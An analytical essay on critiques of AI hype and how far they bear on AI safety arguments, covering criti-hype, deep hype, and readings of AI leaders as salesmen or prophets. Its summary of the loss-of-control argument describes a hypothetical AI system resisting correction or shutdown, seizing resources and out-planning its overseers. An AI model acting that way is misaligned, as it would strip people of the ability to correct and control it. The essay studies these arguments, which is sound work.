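# Critiques of AI hype and their bearing on AI safety arguments

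## What hype critiques claim, and what AI safety arguments claim

Hype about artificial intelligence (AI) is public talk about the technology that goes beyond the evidence and attracts money, attention or authority. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) notes that earlier waves of hype led up to the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell sharply. The present wave grew after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, the heads of several leading AI companies have told the public that their systems would bring abundance and cure diseases, and that systems of this kind might one day wipe out humanity. Many critics see both claims as marketing, and some see them as expressions of a quasi-religious belief.

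People who make AI safety arguments claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through loss of control or misuse, and that this calls for action now. The most serious risk they discuss is existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both critics and worried researchers use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

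Whether a successful critique of AI hype weakens the case for AI safety depends on which claim the critic has made, but people in public debate tend to assume that it always does.

### Hype, hype critique and criti-hype

Definitions of hype differ on whether a hyped claim must be false. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) counts as AI hype any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Support here means reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment. The essay *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* defines hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. Under the first definition, a forecast can be hype and still come true. So someone who describes a prediction about future AI as hype may mean that it is false, or only that nobody has yet shown it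 to be true.

Sociologists are more interested in what hype does. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes hype as a strategy in which people use hyperbole to persuade investors, officials and the public that a technological change is desirable and bound to happen. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves coins the term "deep hype" for promises that reach so far into an undefined future that almost nobody can check them now. The term fits much AGI talk, but not all of it. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as saying that AGI will begin to happen in 2030, a prediction that anyone will be able to check that year.

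A hype critique explains AI developers' claims by their commercial, social or religious function rather than by their truth. Suppose an executive predicts superhuman AI within five years, and a critic responds by pointing to the executive's next funding round. The critic may be right about why the executive made the prediction, but the prediction may still be correct.

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype* for a fault he saw in critics of technology. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) describes criti-hype as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype around the technology it attacks. The critic accepts the inflated claim and turns it into a fear. In Pluralistic's *Three more AI psychoses* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow gives an example from before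 the AI boom, when advertising firms boasted that they could control minds and their opponents spread the boast by denouncing it.

Sharma illustrates the practical harm with an example from 2021, when the American senator Jeff Merkley worried that emotion-recognition software would let governments pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. According to Sharma, the software cannot do this because faces do not reliably reveal feelings. A law based on Merkley's worry might ban the software at protests, but it would leave employers free to use it on job applicants and would lend official support to the makers' claim that it works. Sharma borrows Brock's distinction between "wishful worries" about a mythical version of a technology and the "actual agonies" that the real one causes.

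Vinsel applied the idea to chatbots in 2023, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*. He contrasted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Altman had said that AI would eclipse the agricultural and industrial revolutions and the internet combined. The institute's open letter had asked for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Vinsel complained that both had a feverish picture of the future with little connection to what businesses could reliably do with the tools.

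A critic is guilty of criti-hype only if the claims they adopted are inflated. If a system can do what its makers say, a critic who repeats this with alarm is reporting a fact. Calling an argument criti-hype therefore cannot by itself settle how capable AI is or will become, because the accusation already assumes an answer.

### Five claims that travel together

Critics of AI hype make at least five separate claims, often within one article.

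The most basic hype critique is that companies exaggerate what their systems can do. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told KQED that the technology does not do what its sellers say it does. Doctorow (2026), in *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, argues that the harm comes from a bubble that depends on persuading bosses to replace workers with systems that can't do the work. The modest version of the exaggeration claim is that present products fall short of their advertising. The ambitious version is that present methods can never lead to general intelligence, and Belsunces Gonçalves cites several researchers who think so. There is plenty of evidence for the modest version, but it does not establish the ambitious one.

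The danger-as-advertisement claim is that companies talk of catastrophe because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* makes the claim in its title. It resurfaced in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many readers saw this as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The claim has two parts that need different evidence: that speakers warn in order to sell, and that warnings do help sell.

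According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention and regulation away from present harms such as bias, fraud, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Swoboda and colleagues trace this argument through a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and statements by the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell. Because it is a claim about what people pay attention to, surveys and experiments can test it.

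Some critics go further and allege regulatory capture, in which firms shape their own regulation to their advantage. Belsunces Gonçalves points to Altman's warning about AGI to the United States Senate in May 2023, and to his venture Worldcoin, which offers an identity system for a world full of AI. Altman is therefore helping to build the technology he warns about while selling a remedy for it. This is suggestive, but Belsunces Gonçalves also counts investors who want no regulation at all, such as Marc Andreessen, as part of the same effort to hold on to power. That weakens the wider argument, because if asking for rules and fighting them are both signs of capture, it is hard to say how a company that wasn't seeking capture would behave.

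The last claim is that beliefs about AGI are religious in form, with prophets, a coming transformation, salvation and an apocalypse. Belsunces Gonçalves describes a structure of shared belief "not unlike faith" and quotes both the futurist Ray Kurzweil, on machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, and the investor Ian Hogarth, on "God-like AI". This claim is about where a belief comes from and what it resembles.

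*Deep Hype* is a useful example because all five appear in it. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that imagined existential threats overshadow urgent problems, lend executives moral authority and help to concentrate control in a few hands. Very little of this bears on whether the threats are imaginary. The paper does call AGI a fiction because it is not technically feasible, which would matter a great deal if it were established. But elsewhere it describes feasibility as strongly disputed and cites two researchers who believe that current language models already are AGI, and such a dispute doesn't justify concluding that AGI is infeasible.

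### The safety argument in four steps

Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning behind the fear of losing control of AI, drawing on work by Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Joseph Carlsmith. Slightly condensed, the argument has four steps.

1. The capability step: AI systems become very capable. They plan and act across most domains as well as people do, or much better.
2. The goals step: it is hard to specify what people want such a system to do, and hard to check that it has taken on the intended goal. Russell's illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food.
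3. The resistance step: many different goals give a system reason to avoid correction and to gain resources. A system that someone has switched off cannot finish its task, whatever the task is. The same goes for a system whose goal someone has changed, and more money or computing power helps with nearly anything. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.
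4. The control step: people may therefore lose control. They notice that the system is not doing what they meant, try to correct it, and meet resistance from something that can out-plan them.

The argument does not require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone. It also does not require an "intelligence explosion", in which a system repeatedly improves its own ability to improve itself and quickly surpasses human ability. The mathematician Irving John Good described that possibility in 1965, and Swoboda and colleagues include it as a separate step. If progress is slower, the four steps still hold, but the control step becomes easier to doubt because people have more time to react and more chances to intervene.

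No step is about a company or depends on an executive's honesty. Good's paper came out half a century before OpenAI existed, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, before anyone was using its argument to sell chatbots. However, the capability step is partly a forecast, and people who make it today rely on test results and demonstrations, many of them from the companies. To that extent, a company's reliability does matter.

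Misuse is a separate route to catastrophe that doesn't require an AI system with goals of its own. A person or small group could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack computer networks. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues showed how close beneficial and harmful uses can be by repurposing a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents.

### Which claims meet which steps

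| Hype critique | What it is about | Bearing on the four steps, if true | What else it may affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies exaggerate capabilities | What AI can do now or will be able to do | Contradicts the capability step, provided that it holds for future systems and not only for present products | How soon action is needed |
| Warnings serve as advertising | Speakers' motives, and the effect on sales | Contradicts none | How much weight a company's warning deserves |
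| Warnings distract from present harms | Effects on attention, money and law | Contradicts none | How to divide effort between present and future problems |
| Warnings help incumbents capture regulation | Motives, and effects on the rules | Contradicts none | Which remedies to trust, and who should write them |
| The beliefs are religious in form | The source and shape of belief | Contradicts none | How carefully to re-examine the reasons for the belief |

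Only the exaggeration claim contradicts a premise of the safety arguments, and even that conflict is partial. Sharma's main examples are what he calls impossible AI, systems that claim to read emotion, criminality or sexual orientation from a face. If those tasks can't be done, further progress in AI won't make the products work as claimed. But that doesn't mean software will fail at tasks with a checkable answer, such as writing programs or finding security flaws, and skill at those would be enough for large parts of both the loss-of-control and the misuse scenarios. To challenge the capability step, a critic has to make the stronger claim that AI will not become very capable over the period in question.

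The other four claims and the four steps can all be true. A company might warn of catastrophe purely to impress investors, win favourable rules by doing so, draw reporters away from a story about biased hiring software, and employ people who talk about the future in religious terms. Whether its next system will resist correction would still depend on the system. The company's motives matter only to someone who was worried solely because of what the company said, rather than because they had followed the steps.

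The four claims can still count against what safety advocates propose. An AI safety argument ends in a call for immediate action, and a critic can accept all the premises and still reject the action. The critic might argue that the proposed law would entrench three firms, or that it would use up political effort that people already harmed by AI need more. These objections concern the practical half of the argument and deserve an answer on their own terms.

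There are also objections to the goals, resistance and control steps that don't depend on claims about hype. In a 2024 interview with *El País*, Mitchell made the distraction argument, saying that putting all the focus on existential threats takes attention from things that matter now. She also objected to the goals step, saying she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Swoboda and colleagues quote Steven Pinker's answer to the thought of an all-powerful doomsday computer, which is simply not to build one. This is an objection to the control step, because it implies that people could stop at several points before catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a system far cleverer than people could probably get round any barrier that comes after its creation. Barriers that come before its creation are more promising, and many safety advocates are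 asking for them.

### Who argues what

Scholars of present harms care most about what AI already does to people. Gebru has questioned the credibility of those who praise AI's potential one day and warn of its dangers the next, and she treats the extinction story as a diversion. Bender, another of these scholars, hosts the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater* with the sociologist Alex Hanna, according to New Books Network's *Emily M. Bender on AI Hype*. These scholars' strongest arguments are the modest version of the exaggeration claim and the distraction argument.

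Sociologists of technology study how promises spread, whoever makes them. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) follows chatbot hype through company websites, the blogs and interviews of prominent technologists, and the *New York Times*, and finds that privileged promoters and a media frenzy drive each other. In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, he describes journalists as amplifiers, since a reporter who wants clicks on a story about a big statement by Altman helps spread the hype. In a later essay, summarised in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel scolds progressive scholars who publicly deplore technology's harms but then choose to study whatever emerging technology is fashionable, before it has hurt anybody.

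Political economists, and writers who reason like them, focus on capital and labour. Doctorow argues that AI is a normal technology inside an exceptional bubble, and that critics who call it exceptionally wicked help to sustain the bubble. If AI is normal in his sense, the capability step fails, so his position bears on the risk itself, though his evidence is mostly about finance and the workplace. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* takes a similar approach but criticises talk of hype itself, arguing that it mixes technical questions with social and economic ones and misidentifies the source of the trouble.

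Some of the people who reject extinction warnings work at the top of the industry. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI and then chief AI scientist at Meta, used Twitter to praise Vinsel's essay and describe criti-hype as work that magnifies a technology's imagined dangers and mirrors its promoters' hype (LeCun, 2023). He has also been among the most vocal supporters of the regulatory-capture claim. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Both men had a commercial interest in keeping the public calm, so a critic who discounts warnings because of the speaker's interests would have to discount these reassurances too.

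Safety advocates also often criticize AI companies harshly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a reply to Doctorow from the safety side, calls his conviction about AI "grifters" legitimate and grants that the bubble may burst. But it argues that the dot-com crash did not end the internet, and that a long corporate restructuring or a cheaper technical method could restart growth in AI capabilities after a crash.

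## Close reading: AI leaders described as salesmen

Critics who describe AI leaders as salesmen mostly take a text, such as an essay, blog post or press release, and explain how its wording benefits the company behind it. Columnists and writers of popular books suggest several ways a warning could help sell a product. Academics are more interested in how the heads of a few companies come to speak on everyone's behalf about the future.

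### How a warning could help a sale

The simplest mechanism is that buyers infer power from danger. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that software that could end civilisation can presumably cope with your email. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that investors who have put in so much money need to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history, and an extinction-level technology sounds like that. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Coxon had insisted in his resignation post that the fear inside the laboratories was "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio replies that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, "intentional or not".

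Some of Serazio's own research points the other way. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Other adverts he mentions offer to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. So AI companies seem to sell convenience in their television adverts. If talk of danger helps them sell anything, it probably works on investors and corporate buyers, and television adverts can't show whether it does.

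Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), combine the same mechanism with the distraction argument. They begin with a forum in late 2023 where Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone present for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to machines killing us all. The answers ran from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna regard such numbers as fantasy presented as statistics, and call the talk about them "a ruse" that keeps people too awed to notice daily harms. They contrast this talk with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in 2020 because software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to footage of a thief.

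The spread of answers does suggest that nobody in the room had measured the probability, but a probability that nobody can measure may still be high. Salesmanship also can't account for everyone there. Bender and Hanna name four AI researchers at the forum. Two worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the other two, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were academics.

Bender and Hanna have a better argument about the term "AI", which they say lumps together at least five kinds of automation: making decisions about people, classifying images and web users, recommending products, transcribing or translating, and generating text and pictures. Because a chatbot seems to answer any question, the other kinds can seem intelligent too. People may then trust a program that decides who gets social benefits, although it has almost nothing in common with the chatbot. A safety advocate could accept all of this,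 because the argument concerns misplaced trust in particular products, and Bender and Hanna themselves approve of some well-tested uses, such as flagging X-rays for a radiologist's attention.

### AGI as a story for investors

*AI Generated Business* (Merchant 2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, examines what OpenAI told its funders. In spring 2019 a journalist asked Altman on stage how the company would make money. He said he had no idea, but that OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, and Altman told them he really believed it. Merchant takes this as a fair description of the company's finances at the time, with the promise of AGI taking the place of a business plan.

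Merchant then traces OpenAI's use of the term "AGI". The company put AGI at the centre of its charter in April 2018, two months after it announced new funders and Elon Musk's departure. In February 2019 it withheld its text generator GPT-2 from the public as too dangerous, which Merchant says drew more interest than any news since its founding. A month later it announced a profit-making arm. That July it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft under a headline about "beneficial AGI". Merchant concludes that OpenAI uses the term most at crucial moments in its fundraising. He calls it "immaterial" whether the people involved believe in the risks, and thinks that many clearly do. He argues that the risks help the marketing either way, because executives who want to cut labour costs will find an all-powerful product attractive.

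OpenAI didn't mention AGI in its January 2023 statement announcing a $10 billion partnership with Microsoft, which is an awkward case in Merchant's own timeline. Merchant points out that ChatGPT was still growing very fast then, and that Microsoft's researchers announced "sparks" of AGI two months later, when growth may have been slowing. He could be right, but an explanation that covers both the presence and the absence of the word is hard to test. OpenAI was also raising money or reorganising itself for much of this period, so almost anything it published would fall near one of these events. To establish the link, someone would also have to count how often the company mentioned AGI in quiet months.

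There is also a plainer explanation. According to an OpenAI statement that Merchant quotes, the company's leaders concluded in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. If they believed this, they would naturally talk about AGI when asking for money, since the money was for building it.

### Candour as a technique, and "doom trolling"

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argues that a warning could also make the speaker seem honest, in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times, April 2026). She cites research going back to the 1940s which found that people are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially to educated or sceptical listeners. She adds that Altman has done this since his twenties, when he told a reporter all about the privacy risks of his first start-up's product.

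It is less clear that the research applies here. Admitting that a car is noisy is a small concession made to win trust on everything else. Saying that a product could wreck the economy concedes far more, and the listener may well believe it and want the product banned. Olson limits her argument, saying that nobody without access to Anthropic's Mythos model can easily judge whether the company's warnings about it are scaremongering. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute similarly complained that the limited release kept independent experts from checking the company's claims. Olson also remarked that talk of extinction had gone out of fashion and that executives now preferred to warn about jobs and cybersecurity, but extinction was back in the headlines five months later.

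Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, is angrier. He accuses AI companies of "doom trolling". Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’ and why are AI leaders leaning so heavily into* quotes his definition: companies "solemnly describe the harms that their models will cause, while acting helpless". In *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy paper warning that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames. In his example, Ford regrets this but says it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist.

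Newport then argues that the warnings have no place whether or not the companies believe them. If they believe that their products could cause widespread harm, they must stop at once and put every resource into stopping the other laboratories. If they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders, which he considers just as monstrous. He says companies should instead explain the benefits of their tools, justify the costs and affirm that they don't intend to cause existential damage.

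The Ford comparison leaves out the reply that an AI company would make. Ford can protect its customers from fires by withdrawing its trucks, whatever other carmakers do, but an AI laboratory that stops can't protect its customers if another laboratory builds a system that nobody can control. So a company could sincerely believe in the danger and still think it better to keep building. This may be a bad argument, and it is certainly a convenient one, but it is a third option that Newport's dilemma omits. His remedy also has a drawback, because a company that took his advice but still believed in the danger and kept building would only have stopped telling people about it.

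Only one part of Newport's post bears on the risk itself. He assures readers, as a computer scientist, that companies can build very useful products on generative AI without moving towards existential harm. If that is true of the systems they are actually building, it counts against the capability step of the safety argument, but he gives no argument for it in the post.

### Two essays from 2024

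In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) reads two essays much more closely. Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, which is about a thousand words long, on his personal website on 23 September 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed in October with *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. Barkett treats both as attempts to establish a sociotechnical imaginary, a publicly performed and institutionally backed vision of a desirable future that technology will bring. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed that idea mainly for governments. Barkett thinks it also fits AI companies, except that they have no formal democratic accountability for the futures they describe.

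Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, which examines how a text frames its subject, what it leaves out and what position its author writes from. He finds four operations in both essays.

In the self-exemption move, a writer rejects the role of prophet or propagandist and then takes it on. Amodei first explains why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits. He says, among other reasons, that companies that talk up the benefits "can come off like propagandists" and that he dislikes grandiosity. He then predicts cures for most diseases and a doubled human lifespan.

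Barkett argues that Amodei's preface is not ordinary hedging, because real hedging narrows the claims that follow or introduces real alternatives. He says the preface does neither, and that the essay is no more modest than it would have been without it. Nobody can check that comparison, since no version without the preface exists. Barkett's evidence that Altman exempts himself is weaker still. He cites Altman's remark that the coming age "will not be an entirely positive story", which concedes a risk but doesn't disown prophecy.

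Teleological naturalization means telling history as a journey towards a fixed destination, so that the choices of particular firms and investors look inevitable. Altman writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett observes that a path implies a destination that was there before anyone set out. He also picks out Altman's three-word history of the field, "deep learning worked", which leaves out the companies that bet on it and the people who paid for it.

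Barkett's reading of Amodei is less convincing here. Barkett says that both essays present AGI as historically inevitable, and quotes Amodei on "where humanity was already headed". But in that passage Amodei is talking about democracy and the rule of law, and he introduces the claim with "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". He does say that AI could get people there faster, which is a grand claim about politics but not a claim that AGI is bound to arrive.

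Barkett calls the third operation qualified acknowledgment. The writer admits a problem, explains why people will overcome it, and carries on with the optimistic forecast. On lost jobs, Altman writes, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and adds that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the slowness of the physical world and the need for data. Barkett grants that this is a real analytical effort, but thinks it serves to make the forecasts look like the result of a calculation. Yet no model produced Amodei's figures. He guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, and then says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same time.

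The last of the four is implicit indispensability. Neither writer mentions competitors, revenue or investors, yet each describes a future that people can't reach without firms like his. Barkett finds this partly in the word "we", which shifts between meaning humanity and meaning the company. Amodei's closing line is "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real", and Barkett argues that the preceding ten thousand words of forecasts about civilisation cancel its modesty. But Barkett infers self-promotion from its absence, and constant praise of Anthropic would also have been self-promotion, so either kind of essay would fit his reading.

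Barkett's main conclusion is that the essays' shared structure must come at least partly from the position that the two firms share, since the writers are rivals with different cultures and every reason to sound different. He admits that imitation and common market pressures may have contributed, and that he has no comparable firm whose leader writes differently. The two men's shared history is another possible explanation, because Amodei worked at OpenAI until 2020 and they had spent years there talking about the same future. Two essays aren't enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

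Barkett's critique is milder than Newport's in that he says Amodei's preface is "not evidence of bad faith" and that he is not arguing that either man is wrong about AGI. But it is also more ambitious, because he sees the essays as more than signals to investors. He argues that writing such an essay helps to create the role of authorised steward of humanity's future, which the writer then appears simply to occupy. He therefore thinks disclosure rules would not be enough. He wants public forums in which the companies have to appear as commercial actors with interests, and in which people name the turning points in AI development as choices.

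Barkett's reading is also in tension with the rest of the salesman critique. Newport describes executives who play up danger, while Barkett says the 2024 essays play it down, with every risk giving way to the upside. Both could be right, as they are discussing different texts. But if talk of benefits and talk of dangers both count as salesmanship, the critique will fit whatever an AI company publishes, and we learn little from the fit. Amodei seems to have expected the opposite suspicion from Newport's, since in 2024 he thought talk of benefits would look like propaganda. Safety advocates also complain about leaders who concede risks without letting them change their forecasts. If Barkett is right about qualified acknowledgment, the two essays are a poor reason to feel reassured about AI safety.

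### Deep hype and its nine uncertainties

Belsunces Gonçalves looks at vagueness, whereas Barkett looks at rhetoric. Ordinary hype makes an opportunity seem about to pass, and it collapses when the product disappoints. Deep hype makes the opportunity seem to remain open, because its promises are too distant to check. Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine uncertainties that help sustain this impression. The first four in the table are about AGI itself, and the other five are about its consequences.

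| Uncertainty | What stays open | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | What "general" means | Most papers on AGI don't define "general purpose" |
| Application | What people would do with AGI | Hassabis speaks of curing terrible diseases, finding new energy sources and colonising the galaxy |
| Temporal | When it will arrive | Altman said in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away |
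| Value | How it would make money | OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits |
| Governance | Who should make the rules, and how strict they should be | At the Senate hearing where Altman gave his warning, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that AGI was not that close |
| Economic | Who gains and who loses | Altman predicts that many goods will become far cheaper, while critics expect more inequality |
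| Geopolitical | Whether states will race for it | Analysts at the RAND Corporation compare AGI to nuclear technology |
| Existential | Whether humanity flourishes or dies out | Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, imagines people uploading their minds; others warn of extinction |
| Ethical | What the present owes the future | Andreessen describes deaths that a slowdown in AI fails to prevent as "a form of murder" |

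The uncertainty about timing helps promoters most. They can present AGI as close enough to justify investment now and distant enough that nobody can hold them to a date. Amodei wrote in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026, or much later, so no result could prove his forecast wrong. But Hassabis has named a year, and so has Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who in 2011 gave even odds that AGI would exist by 2028. The profit threshold is strange, but company accounts would show whether it had been met.

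Uncertainty by itself also doesn't show that anyone is exploiting it. The uses and value of every new technology are unclear at first. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that the ambiguity about AGI's economic value "is no accident" and that timelines often shift with funding cycles. To support this, he would need to compare dated forecasts with funding rounds, which he doesn't do. His history is also unreliable in places. He writes that the Future of Life Institute's open letter appeared six days after the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, but it came out in March.

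The theory fits the existential uncertainty least well, and that is the uncertainty that matters most for AI safety. Belsunces Gonçalves claims that fear of extinction attracts investment and concentrates control. That may describe Altman, but it doesn't describe Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose 2023 article in *Time* called for shutting down AI development. If governments had done as he asked, the investment would have ended. His warnings might still have helped the companies by accident, but that claim would need evidence.

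Belsunces Gonçalves does identify a weakness that some warnings share with some promises. A prediction that AI will cause catastrophe, without a date or mechanism, is as hard to check as a promise of abundance. Warnings that give a date or a mechanism don't have this problem. Coxon, for example, wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

### Trying the four operations on a text from 2026

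Barkett's operations should be useful on other texts, such as Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI Builds Itself*. The report is a company document rather than a personal essay, and Barkett didn't discuss it, so the reading that follows is original. Observational Epidemiology's *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Newport quotes the report's key phrases. Anthropic wrote that AI may be getting closer to "autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company hoped that this would do "enormous good" and worried that humans might lose control.

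The phrase "its own successor" is a clear example of teleological naturalization. It suggests that one model follows another as an heir follows a monarch, and it leaves out the managers who approve the budget for each new model. But if the system really is doing the design work, the phrase is accurate.

Qualified acknowledgment is harder to interpret. The hope and the fear appear together, and an analyst could say that "enormous good" makes the danger part of a hopeful message, as in Altman's essay. Newport read the same report and thought that the danger was the whole message. The phrases alone don't show which reading is right.

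The best evidence that AI leaders present themselves as indispensable is Newport's parody, in which Ford excuses itself by pointing to "less cautious" rivals. If the parody represents the report's reasoning fairly, Anthropic was presenting itself as the careful firm in a reckless field. This implies that Anthropic is needed, but the company makes the claim openly and by comparison with competitors, whom the 2024 essays never mention.

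Coxon's resignation post contains a self-exemption, unlike any of the quoted phrases. He says that this is not a marketing stunt, then makes about the largest claim anyone could make for a technology. The post has the same form as Amodei's preface. But Coxon had just left the company, so his post can't be explained by Barkett's argument that a leading firm's position draws its chief executive into writing like this.

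The result of this exercise depends heavily on the analyst, who chose the text, the phrases and the level of generality at which two sentences count as doing the same thing. Another reader might have chosen differently, and Barkett gives no rules that would make two readers agree. He also acknowledges that he studied how the essays work as texts, not how anyone responded to them, so he can't say whether they persuaded any investors or voters.

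A more serious problem with using the method against AI warnings is that a true warning could give the same result. An engineer who works for a dam's owner might know that the dam is about to fail and warn the town below. She tells the town that she is no alarmist. She says the water has been rising for nine days and will reach the top tonight. She grants that the dam once survived a worse flood, but says it was newer then. She asks everyone to follow the company's engineers, since only they have the drawings. Her warning contains all four operations, but it is true and the people in the town should leave.

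Barkett suggests extending the comparison to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and studying how different publics respond. Including people who give similar warnings but have nothing to sell, such as university researchers, would help even more. If they also use the four operations, the operations are probably common in warnings and forecasts generally, and commercial position explains less than he thinks.

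## The study of religion: AI leaders described as prophets

Scholars who compare AI culture to religion mostly assume that its leaders believe what they say, and they ask what kind of belief it is, where it came from and how it spreads. Their approach can therefore apply to people like Yudkowsky, who don't fit the critique of AI leaders as salesmen who needn't believe their own pitch.

### From Noble to Epstein

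The comparison is much older than ChatGPT. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that for about a thousand years many Western inventors had seen their work as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost in the Fall. He counted AI researchers among their heirs. J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen use his phrase in *Digital intervention*, their introduction to a group of 2026 essays on AI in The Immanent Frame by scholars of religion and other fields. They add a more local source, California's mix of counterculture and spiritual experiment, from which Silicon Valley grew.

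Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and technology, made a narrower comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), based on popular science books by AI researchers and roboticists such as Kurzweil and Hans Moravec. *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) quotes his definition of apocalyptic belief, in which believers see the world as divided in two, feel alienated in it, expect a transcendent new world that will end the division, and expect to live there in purified bodies. Kurzweil's prediction that people will merge with machines fits this definition quite well.

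Warnings of extinction fit Geraci's version of the comparison badly. *AI Apocalypse?* (AP, 2025) explains that the word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for revelation, and that ancient apocalypses encouraged people in times of persecution by promising them a new world. If AI kills everyone, there is no new world for anyone to live in. Geraci's version therefore applies mostly to the promises AI leaders make, and much less to the dangers.

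Geraci also told AP that twenty years ago "that fantasy, true or not, wasn't really generating a lot of money", whereas Altman now has a financial reason to say that AGI is close. The belief existed before there was much money in it, which is evidence against the view that money produced it, but money may still explain why company heads repeat it so often.

The humanist chaplain Greg Epstein brought the comparison to a wider public with his 2024 book *Tech Agnostic*. In an adapted extract, *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he argues that technologists keep recycling religious themes because people developed those themes to cope with anxiety about death and the future. One of his interviewees, the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon, says that the resurrection of the dead and the technological singularity are the same thing. Cannon is open about his religion,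 though, and it is harder for Epstein to show that people who call themselves secular believe something similar.

### Five features and the evidence for them

Writers who describe AI leaders as prophets point to some or all of five features: a coming transformation, salvation or doom, a chosen group who must act, ritual, and a moral code.

The easiest prophetic theme to find in AI leaders' statements is a coming transformation. Altman said in an interview for TED Talks that people today are living through the moment when humans stop being the smartest thing on Earth. Kurzweil told AP that by 2045 humans will be a million times more powerful. When asked whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes.

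The same person often predicts both salvation and doom. In February 2022 Altman wrote on Twitter that people could build AGI, colonise space and cure all human diseases. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Epstein also finds an equivalent of hell in a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk. A user of LessWrong, the web forum that Yudkowsky founded, imagined a future superintelligence that would torture everyone who had heard of it and failed to help build it. Epstein describes the idea as the basis of a larger and more influential belief community than any AI church, but he doesn't count the believers. Yudkowsky says he banned discussion of the idea on the forum.

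Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was president of the Future of Life Institute when it published its open letter, told AP that the heads of the four big American AI companies were "modern-day prophets with four different versions of the Gospel". He said each of them claims the technology is so dangerous that he has to build it and nobody else may. Newport mocked the same excuse in his parody of Ford, but Tegmark treats it as a religious belief.

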